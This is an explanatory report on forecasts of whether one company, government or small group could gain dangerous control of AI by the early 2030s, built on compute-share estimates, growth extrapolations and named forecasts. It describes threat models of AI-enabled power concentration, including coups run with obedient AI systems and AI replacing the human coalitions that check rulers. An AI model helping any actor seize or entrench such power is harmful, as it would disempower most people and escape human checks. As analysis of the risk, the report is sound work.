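# Forecasts of whether a single company or government will gain dangerous control of AI by the early 2030s

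## The thresholds and what counts as a single actor

AI-driven power concentration is the possibility that artificial intelligence will give one company, one government or a small group so much power that nobody else can hold it in check. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two arguments for concern. The first is that large undertakings have always needed many willing and able people, but AI systems may take over their work. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. The second is that a developer whose AI systems can improve AI may pull far ahead of its competitors.

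Only a few companies and governments could gain dangerous control of AI. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. The hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own the largest networks of data centres. Most of the leading companies are subject to the government of either the United States or China.

Forecasts of whether a single actor will gain dangerous control of AI by the early 2030s can reach different answers from the same facts if they define the threshold or the actor differently. A threshold is a stated level of control over AI beyond which others could no longer check the actor that holds it. A single actor is one company, one government, or a small group in command of either, able to act without others' consent.

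### Market share and dangerous control

Very large market shares are already common in AI. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, puts the American chip designer Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. Yet Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its chips, and its customers decide what to run on them. Nvidia has bargaining power and high profits, but it cannot dictate what anyone does with AI.

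The online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* proposes market share, counted in compute, revenue or research breakthroughs, as a measure of how far a few organisations dominate AI development, and treats this as separate from other kinds of concentration. Dangerous control goes beyond market dominance. Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. They define concentration of power as extreme when three things happen together: AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power, the actor or group uses it to disempower most people severely, and the resulting order sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or undo it.

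An actor can gain dangerous control through better models, through chips and data centres, or by combining AI with some other advantage, such as a state's security services. A lead in models may build up over years, open suddenly when AI begins to improve AI, or pass immediately to another actor who steals the systems or seizes them by force or by law.

Disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic (control over what people can know). A coup would be political disempowerment, and the mass loss of income from work would be economic disempowerment. Acquiring power does not by itself disempower people, since an actor could hold great power over AI and leave elections and courts alone.

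Stead and Hobbs name several ways power could become entrenched. Rulers and chief executives have so far needed a coalition of generals, officials or directors who could turn on them, and loyal AI systems might replace that coalition. Ordinary people have had leverage because others needed their labour, spending and military service. Rival countries and companies have often brought leaders down, but a self-reinforcing lead in AI could prevent this. Societies might also come to depend on the AI systems, and their built-in values might outlast the people who chose them.

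Even a successful coup may not meet this standard. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so an actor who seized one government could still be far from extreme concentration of power.

### Five candidate thresholds

Stead and Hobbs attach no numbers to their definition, but a forecaster needs something to count. Five measures appear in discussions of the subject, some much easier to observe than others.

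The easiest threshold to measure is a majority of the world's AI compute, meaning more than half of the total stock of specialised chips on which developers train and run models. The literature offers little support for any exact figure. In a fictional scenario that 80,000 Hours wrote to illustrate the risk, a president tries and fails to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the compute behind US AI systems, but that figure is invented and covers only US systems.

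A capability lead is the time the nearest rival needs to match the leader's best model, usually given in months. The lead is too long to close if rivals fall further behind with each generation of models despite trying hard to catch up, or if the leader can block them before they catch up. The number of months alone is not enough to judge this, because a six-month lead matters far more when models improve quickly than when they improve slowly.

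A developer has sole possession of automated AI research if its AI systems do all the work of improving AI, from the idea to the finished successor, without slowing down when people step out of the process, and no other developer can do the same. 80,000 Hours expects that competitors might follow with automated research of their own, so how long the first developer stays alone matters as much as who gets there first.

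The case for setting the threshold at more than half of world output comes from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an exploratory essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It assumes that bigger economies grow faster after full automation. A country with more than half of world output could then outgrow all the others combined, even without trade, while a country with less than half could lose ground to the others if they traded together. National accounts would show when a country had passed half. Forethought presents this as an economic route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Passing half would not be enough on its own, because the country would still have to stop others from copying its technology.

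Independence from human cooperation is the hardest threshold to measure. An actor reaches it when AI systems can do the work of its employees, officials and soldiers, so that it could carry on even if all of them refused to work, resigned or mutinied. No regular statistic records whether an actor could do this.

The measures relate to different parts of Stead and Hobbs's definition. Compute, a capability lead and automated research all concern the acquisition of power. Output also concerns economic disempowerment, and independence from human cooperation mainly concerns entrenchment. A company could therefore pass the compute threshold while courts, customers and its own engineers still constrained it. A government could also stop needing its people's consent with much less than half of the world's compute.

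### Who counts as one actor

According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two thirds of global AI compute. The three companies compete with each other, and none has a majority alone, but they would have well over half if they acted as one. So would the United States, if every company under its jurisdiction counted as part of a single actor.

A company may also own a chip that another company uses, and a government may have legal authority over both companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains why Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, keeps separate tallies of owners and users. When a developer rents computing power, Epoch AI assigns it to the cloud company in the tally of owners. The same chip can therefore appear under Google in one tally and under Anthropic in the other, and adding the two tallies together would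 count it twice.

Google looks most powerful when measured by the compute it owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company. About half of that capacity goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own Gemini models. Much of the other half runs advertising, recommendations and search. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, uses slightly less than half of Google's total, and it is unsure whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Customers decide what runs on the chips they rent until their contracts end, but Google could then keep the capacity for itself. The compute Google uses is therefore the better guide to what it can do this month, but the compute it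 owns is a better guide to what it could do over several years.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) places Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the five largest frontier developers by compute used, though its cloud partners own virtually all of the hardware. Those partners include Google and SpaceX, which develop competing models. A company in this position could in principle use most of the world's compute and still not count as a single actor, because it would need its suppliers' continuing consent.

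Even the amount of computing power that Anthropic uses is open to dispute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Anthropic may lack operational control of the chips that do this work, in which case it could not move them to research. Epoch AI counts these chips as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for them and books the revenue. It excludes the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models because OpenAI did not pay for them. Whether such chips are counted can change the estimate for either company by roughly 10 to 25%.

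The US government has legal authority over American AI compute, which it already exercises through export controls on AI chips, but it does not own most of that compute or run the companies that do. It is doubtful that this authority makes it a single actor at present. Forethought observes that American companies compete to sell their technology abroad, and that Washington would have to block many profitable sales to keep a lead for the country. The United States might do so if it were perfectly coordinated, but it is not. Forethought thinks a small group that had staged a coup could achieve such coordination, with obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy.

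Legal authority therefore determines what a government could take, but it is evidence of control only when the government uses it. Stead and Hobbs count seizure by policy or coercion among the instantaneous ways to acquire power, and they describe the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning shot. The same caution applies to China, because "China" in Epoch AI's tally of owners means companies based in mainland China, whether or not the state owns them. Companies also appear to own most of the "sovereign AI" projects that governments promote.

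### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of counting chips, because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. One H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. The H100 can perform 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or nearly two quadrillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, equals about two thirds of an H100e. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares 16-bit performance instead.

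The unit is based on manufacturers' peak specifications, but actual performance varies. The world total also depends on whether one counts chips sold or chips running. If chips start running three months after delivery, Epoch AI's estimate of the working stock at the end of 2025 is about a fifth below the stock sold. If the delay is six months, it is about two fifths below. Using a smaller total increases the calculated share of any developer whose running capacity is known.

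Most of the figures are estimates with wide ranges, because developers rarely publish chip counts. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts into H100e by assuming that they hold Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sells them. The ranges for two owners can overlap even when one clearly has more, because some of the uncertainty is about the total number of chips sold, and an error in that total would shift both estimates in the same direction.

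### Three kinds of forecast

Trend extrapolation assumes that measured growth rates will continue. If an actor has a share *s₀* of world compute today, and each year its compute multiplies by *a* and the world's by *w*, then its share after *t* years is *s₀* × (*a*/*w*)^*t*. An actor that quadruples its compute each year while the world's triples will see its share grow by a third annually. The method shows when the actor would cross a threshold if both rates held, and how much that date depends on the difference between them, but not whether the rates will hold. Epoch AI calls its own calculation of this kind naïve and warns that the record is too short for stable trendlines. The formula must also fail eventually, because no share can exceed 100%. As the leading developers absorb the remaining compute, either their growth slows to the industry's pace or the industry's growth speeds up. Past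 trends also would not reveal a coming merger or nationalisation.

A scenario forecast is a detailed story of one possible future. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, an imaginary company automates AI research, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives to stay ahead of China, and the company's models come to supply most of the council's advice. The executives end up in effective control without seizing power. Such a story can show how an actor might cross a threshold through steps that each look reasonable, and a critic can point to the step where a court or a competitor would have intervened. A scenario doesn't include a probability unless its writers add one, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely, even if it makes the story more convincing.

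Stated probabilities come from surveys, forecasting tournaments and individual experts. They cover the whole question, including the mergers, laws and accidents that a trend line leaves out, and forecasters who answer many questions build a record that others can check. But the answers depend on wording. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of full automation was decades earlier when they were asked about all human tasks than when they were asked about all human occupations, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. "Dangerous control of AI" is even more open to interpretation. A good record on elections or product launches is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting such control, because no company or government has yet crossed a threshold of this kind.

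## A majority of the world's AI computing power in one company

No company is close to having half of the world's AI compute. Google, the largest owner, had about a quarter at the end of 2025. OpenAI, probably the largest user, had 10% to 15% of the chips in operation. Both shares are growing, and one company could pass half around 2030 if it kept outgrowing the rest of the world as fast as the leaders did in 2025.

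### Compute by owner

Google's quarter of the world total was equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About three quarters of it is in TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. In Epoch AI's latest figures, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of world compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. An earlier edition put their share at about two thirds.

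Meta had about 2.3 million H100e of this, a little over a tenth of the world total. The other four companies, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, together had about 60% of the world total, so on these figures Amazon, Microsoft and Google cannot have the two thirds that Stead and Hobbs attribute to them.

Epoch AI infers ownership from chip sales. It uses reported revenue to estimate how many chips Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs) have delivered, then divides Nvidia's and AMD's chips among the buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's.

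Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range instead of a single value. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Epoch AI then reports the middle result and the range that contains 90% of the results. For Google's whole fleet, that range is 4.3 to 5.9 million H100e, which is between 21% and 29% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide.

The count omits smuggled chips and the small numbers of custom chips that Meta and Microsoft make. Epoch AI also doesn't apply a strict legal test of ownership, so a data centre that a company shares with outside investors may count entirely as the company's. The rule for TPUs will become less reliable because Broadcom plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom shipped TPUs totalling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than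 OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

Google's share rose during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 1.4 million H100e at the end of 2024, so its fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025 while the world's tripled. If Google kept growing 22% faster than the world, it would own half of all AI compute by the middle of 2029. But one year is little evidence of a trend, and the estimates of Google's fleet at the start and end of 2025 are both uncertain. Given their ranges, the fleet could have grown anywhere from 2.5-fold to 5.4-fold, and at the lower figure Google's share would have fallen.

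### Compute by user

Epoch AI published tentative estimates of developers' compute in May 2026 and a fuller set in September. The table gives the September figures. The last column divides each median by 16 million H100e, the approximate stock in operation if chips take three months to start running.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
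|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of running compute. The newer figures mostly support Epoch AI's conclusion in May that the five together probably used less than half of the world's compute. If chips took six months to start work, however, only about 12 million H100e would have been running, and the five would have had 51%. That 51% is too high, because the longer delay would also have left Google and Meta with fewer running chips for their AI developers to use. Much of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation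 systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

The estimate for OpenAI is based on an electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. How much computing power this represents depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt powers about 690 H100e of Nvidia's Hopper chips or about 1,210 H100e of the newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also gives a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW includes cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips than estimated.

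Epoch AI checked the estimate from electricity by converting OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion into chips at the rental prices of the time. This gave 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the electricity estimate. The gap is larger for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the electricity method gives 384,000.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because the 1.4 GW figure comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power runs Trainium2 chips, which do about a quarter less computing per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. Reported spending suggests a lower total. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, but the memo puts its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year may each explain part of the difference.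 The total is unlikely to be far below a million H100e, because the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

Epoch AI bases its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta on the chips the parent company owns. It estimates that 69% of Google's chips were running and that DeepMind could use 46% of those, though the true share may be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Its equivalent figure for Meta is 52%, and both figures are largely guesses.

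OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown quickly since the end of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's tripling. Anthropic has also arranged to use much more compute in future, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

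SpaceX, by contrast, has rented some of its chips to competitors. By mid-2026 it owned about 1.4 million H100e but had rented Colossus 1, a data centre of about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. That left its own AI developer, SpaceXAI, with at most about 1.1 million.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its record so far

One of the most detailed public forecasts of compute shares accompanied AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario forecast in which AI systems take over AI research. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean calculated this rate by multiplying the expected annual growth in chip efficiency (1.35 times) by that in the total chip area produced (1.65 times). Dean expected production through the end of 2027 to be limited mainly by the supply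 of high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, which joins that memory to processors.

Dean expected the use of compute to become concentrated. The leading developer, which he assumed for illustration would be OpenAI, would go from using 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, when Google's AI developers would use 16% and Anthropic 11%. Ownership would remain much more evenly spread, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon holding the largest shares at 18% each. Microsoft's growth would come from serving OpenAI and much of Amazon's from serving Anthropic, so competing developers would use compute owned by competing companies. The leading developer would itself own only about 6% of the world's compute.

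Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 10% below Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million sold. The two figures are close because two errors in his forecast offset each other: his starting stock was too high and his growth rate was too low. He started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and expected the stock to roughly double in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled, which implies that it started at about 6.7 million.

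Dean's forecast of the growth rate looks too low, and for future years that rate matters more than the current level. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of Epoch AI's data, reports that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. If the stock tripled again in 2026, it would reach about 60 million H100e at the end of the year, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million.

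Dean's forecast of the leading developer's share has closely matched later estimates. He forecast 9% of world compute for July 2025 to February 2026, and Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 9% of the chips sold, or 11% of those running. His forecasts for individual owners were less accurate. He expected Google's share to fall from 21%, but it rose. He also expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, about three times what Epoch AI's figures imply.

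### When one developer could pass half

Epoch AI illustrates how a share of world compute can grow by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20%. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

The same calculation works for a single developer. In the table, the developer starts with a 12% share at the end of 2025, which is within Epoch AI's range for OpenAI.

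| End of year | Two developers, growing 33% faster than the world | One developer, growing 33% faster | One developer, growing 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 27% | 16% | 14% |
| 2027 | 36% | 21% | 17% |
| 2028 | 47% | 28% | 21% |
| 2029 | 63% | 38% | 25% |
| 2030 | 84% | 51% | 30% |
| 2031 | over 100% | 67% | 36% |
| 2033 | over 100% | over 100% | 52% |

A developer whose computing power grows 33% faster than the world's passes half of the world total around the end of 2030, and one growing only 20% faster does so late in 2033. The starting share matters somewhat less. At 33% faster growth, the developer would pass half in early 2030 if it started at 15%, and in the summer of 2031 if it started at 10%. The 21% share at the end of 2027 is close to Dean's 20%, even though Dean expected both the developer and the world to grow more slowly. His leading developer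 grows 3.4-fold a year and his world 2.25-fold, so the developer's share grows by half each year, but from a lower base.

It is uncertain whether the gap in growth rates will persist. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute again in 2026. The hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing at about 70% a year, which suggests the world's compute will at most triple again. OpenAI has forecast a power capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold a year before that.

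The larger difficulty is that rivals are growing quickly too. If all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, together they would be using every chip in the world by the spring of 2029, and OpenAI would have only 28%. At the same growth rates, two rivals that each started at 12% would both reach half at the end of 2030, and neither would ever have a majority. A developer must therefore outgrow the world and also outgrow its closest competitors by a wide margin. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 80% of world compute, one of them would need about 1.7 times as much as the other to have more than half.

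A gap of that size could open within a few years. If two developers started level and one quadrupled its compute every year while the other tripled it, the faster one would have 1.7 times as much in less than two years. Anthropic's spending has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's has been tripling. However, Anthropic has been catching up, and rapid growth is easier for the smaller company. Its growth so far doesn't show that it would keep growing faster after drawing level.

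Growth must also slow well before a share reaches 100%. If two developers start a year with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it while the total triples, everyone else's compute can still grow 2.75-fold. If they start with half, it can only double. If they start with two thirds, which they would reach in early 2030 in Epoch AI's illustration, it cannot grow at all. To keep quadrupling after that, they would have to take over chips that other companies were already using for search, advertising or their own models.

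Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth after the spare capacity is used up would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to grow to more than $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI is greatly accelerating economic growth by then. But slower growth would not undo the concentration, because a developer that grows at the same pace as the industry keeps its share.

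### Dylan Patel's prediction for 2028

The widely repeated claim that two developers will soon control most of the world's compute comes from *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 podcast interview with Dylan Patel, who founded the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the compute added worldwide in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027, reaching half by the end of that year. If the trend continued, they would control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028.

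Patel's forecast is only slightly faster than Epoch AI's illustration, in which the two developers together pass half of the world's AI computing power in early 2029. His 2027 numbers are more reliable than an extrapolated trend because they rely partly on contracts the developers have already signed. His 2028 numbers depend more on the trend.

Patel expects the world to add 30 GW of AI compute in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic take 30% of the 2026 additions and 45% of the 2027 additions, they will have added 31.5 GW by the end of 2027. To have half of the 150 GW added over the three years, they would need another 43.5 GW in 2028, or 62% of that year's total. Counting older chips, of which they have fewer, would raise the share they need. But Patel says the newest chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation, so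 a large share of the most recent additions counts for more than the gigawatts suggest. Either way, for the two developers to have half of all compute by 2028, their share of new compute has to keep rising to well over half.

Patel expects this because the two developers can outbid everyone else. A megawatt of AI compute rents for about $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. SpaceX, which earns less from its own models, already finds it more profitable to rent chips to Anthropic.

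Patel is less confident about larger shares. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), calculated that the two developers would together have about 100 GW by the end of 2028 if each kept tripling its power capacity. Patel replied that they would have to take 70% to 80% of that year's new compute. He thought this would be difficult at close to current prices, and that the developers might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt. He also doubted that Google, Meta and Amazon would be willing to sell that much.

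The prediction is also about two competitors' combined share. If they split the compute evenly, each would have little more than a quarter at the end of 2028, close to the 28% in the table above for a single fast-growing developer.

### What could break the trend

A shortage of money could slow the growth of AI compute, but the effect on each company's share depends on which companies run short first. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors. If they cut back after OpenAI and Anthropic had reserved capacity, the two developers' share would rise faster.

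The developers could also run short of money, since they have promised to pay for computing years in advance. In an interview earlier in 2026, Patel recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been cautious about buying compute because the company could go bankrupt if revenue grew more slowly than expected. Lenders and suppliers seem willing to help for now. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Nvidia was also backing an OpenAI data centre in Ohio with $100 billion in credit support, according to news that appeared the same month alongside The Information's *Nebius and CoreWeave Tout Short-Term Cloud Deals, While AWS Goes Long*.

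Money becomes a tighter limit around 2029, when Dylan Patel expects the world to be adding 90–100 GW a year. In the interview, he and Dwarkesh Patel put the cost of 100 GW at about $5 trillion at current prices. Dylan Patel said that advance spending on buildings and power plants would bring the annual total to $7–10 trillion. The total for 2026, about $1 trillion, is already almost 1% of world output.

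Chip production may be the longest-lasting limit. Kandek (2026), in *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh*, summarises Patel's view that the long-run bottleneck is semiconductor manufacturing, especially the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. By August, Patel expected ASML to build about 100 a year by 2030. Carl Zeiss supplies the mirrors inside them, and Patel did not expect anyone to pay for a drastic expansion of the supply chain within three years. Dean also expected a slowdown after 2027, when the supply of silicon wafers would reduce annual growth in chip production from 1.65 times to about 1.25 times.

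Scarce chips do not prevent concentration, though. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. If supply growth slows, the companies that earn the most from each chip can still buy a larger share of the chips, and smaller developers may have to do without. A shortage would slow the growth of the leaders' computing power but might increase their share of the total.

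Patel considers regulation a more direct threat to the leaders. When he spoke, OpenAI had recently stopped training models for two weeks and had not yet released its Astra model, and he thought Anthropic was also withholding its best work. A developer that cannot sell its best model earns less from each megawatt, so it cannot bid as much for more compute, and developers of open-weight models can compete for it more easily. Restrictions on new data centres, which Patel sees spreading in several American states, would instead reduce the supply of compute for everyone and raise its price.

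Chip owners have considerable power over OpenAI and Anthropic. Most cloud companies sign up a tenant before they build, because they need the tenant's commitment to borrow the money. SpaceX and Meta can afford to build first, then either use the chips themselves or sell access at a much higher price. Patel says SpaceX has charged $25–40 million per megawatt, around two to three times the usual rate. Epoch AI reports that Google has also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. If more owners built first and charged higher prices, they would take a larger share of the developers' profits, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have less to spend on expansion.

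Chip owners that develop their own models may also want their chips back when a customer's contract ends. SemiAnalysis describes five-year terms as typical, so contracts from 2025 and 2026 would start to expire in 2030 and 2031, around when a single developer might pass half of the world's AI computing power. But the chips under those contracts would be old by then and a small part of the total, so owners' willingness to sign new contracts matters more.

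Both leading developers are trying to reduce this dependence. OpenAI is developing its own chip, and Anthropic is buying TPUs to run in data centres outside Google's cloud. As these projects grow, the gap between the compute the developers own and the compute they use should narrow. But Dean forecast that the leading developer would own only 6% of world compute at the end of 2027.

A merger could give one company a majority much sooner than growth alone. Today the merger would have to be very large. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and would need roughly half of what the other four hyperscalers own. Buying Anthropic would add at most 6 percentage points to Google's share, and most of the chips Anthropic uses belong to other companies. No two developers together are close to using half of the world's running compute, and even OpenAI and Google DeepMind had only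 about a fifth between them. In Epoch AI's illustration, a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would create a company with more than half of the world's AI compute in early 2029, nearly two years before either could get there alone.

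## Shares of computing power held by the United States and China

If a whole country counts as one actor, one actor can hold most of the world's AI compute without any merger. The United States has had a majority since at least early 2024, when its five hyperscalers alone owned 63%. China is a distant second and is forecast to remain so through 2031.

### Chips in a country, chips its companies own and chips its government could take

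Customs records and estimates of domestic production show roughly where AI chips end up. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had reached a similar result by a different method. It listed more than 500 large systems from public sources and found about three quarters of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Public sources reveal less about China, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on such systems as lower bounds.

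| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute located in the country, added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Known AI supercomputers located in the country, early 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute owned by the country's companies, end of 2025 | more than 71% | just over 5% |

The 71% covers only the five hyperscalers, so the share held by all American companies is higher. American companies often build data centres abroad, so the share of computing power located in the United States can differ from the share American companies own.

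The computing power a government could commandeer is harder to count. A government can send officials or soldiers into any data centre on its territory, whoever owns the chips, so location is the best guide to what it could take by force. The US government could also order American companies to hand over their capacity abroad, but the host country controls the site and its electricity. The Chinese government could take every chip in China, including smuggled ones, but not those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

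The US government has some power even over foreign-owned chips abroad, because it can attach conditions to their sale. It can use this power to deny compute to a rival, but not to run its own models. The US and Chinese governments might not take command of private compute, but if both did, the United States would have well over half of the world's compute and China about a tenth.

### China's share in H100-equivalents and in gigawatts

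China's share more than doubles when measured by electrical power instead of computing power. *Europe 2031*, a 2026 scenario forecast about Europe's place in AI, draws on Epoch AI's data and gives China around 5% of the world total in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts. The shares differ because Chinese companies own less efficient chips. Their largest source of computing power is now Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, and many of their Nvidia chips are models such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules.

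If a country has 11.5% of the world's gigawatts but 5% of its computing power, its chips do about 40% as much computing per watt as everyone else's. This follows from the formula for the country's share of computing power, *gr* / (*gr* + 1 − *g*), where *g* is its fraction of the world's gigawatts and *r* is the ratio of its chips' computing per watt to everyone else's.

A real data centre gives almost the same ratio. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. That is 39% of the figure for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 69% of that for the older Hopper generation.

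*Europe 2031* measures computing power in gigawatts because they are useful for planning power stations and grids, but the unit overstates how much AI China can train or run.

### What the estimates leave out

Epoch AI's 5% excludes chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Nvidia's sales already include them, so they are counted in the world total of about 20 million H100e, but under the wrong owners. Counting them as China's would raise its share to about 9%, with a range of 7% to 13%. The 9% is close to the 10% estimated from customs data, which may include some of the same chips. For instance, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

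The estimates also exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. Nobody has measured this rented compute well. In the compute forecast for AI 2027, Dean guessed that China used half of the compute outside the United States and China, because so much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore. This raised his estimate of China's share at the end of 2024 from the 9% that four large companies owned to the 14% that China used.

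Official Chinese figures do not suggest a large hidden stock of chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites a total of 788 exaFLOP/s of 16-bit computing power in June 2025, announced at a Chinese industry conference, and a projection of 1,037 exaFLOP/s by the end of that year from the market research firm IDC. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaFLOP/s at that precision, so the projection equals roughly a million H100e, or 5% of the world total. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate but does not rule out a large hidden stock, since the official count may also omit smuggled chips.

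### Forecasts to 2031

*Europe 2031* projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW in 2031. A little under 70% would be in the United States, about 15% in China, slightly over 5% in Europe and around 11% elsewhere.

*Europe 2031* bases its estimate of the world's total computing power on an earlier projection of 435 GW by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It assumes slower growth because chip production is limited, with the annual rate falling from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. As a check, it estimates that about 700 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines will exist by then. If half of their output went to AI chips, they could supply 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031.

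The regional shares have a weaker basis. The European figure comes from a list of existing and announced data centres, and the estimate for the rest of the world draws on announced projects. China's rise to 15% follows work that the AI Futures Project had not yet published. An earlier draft of *Europe 2031* describes that work as part of a coming "AI 2030" scenario. The American share is the remainder, so any error in the other three shares changes it.

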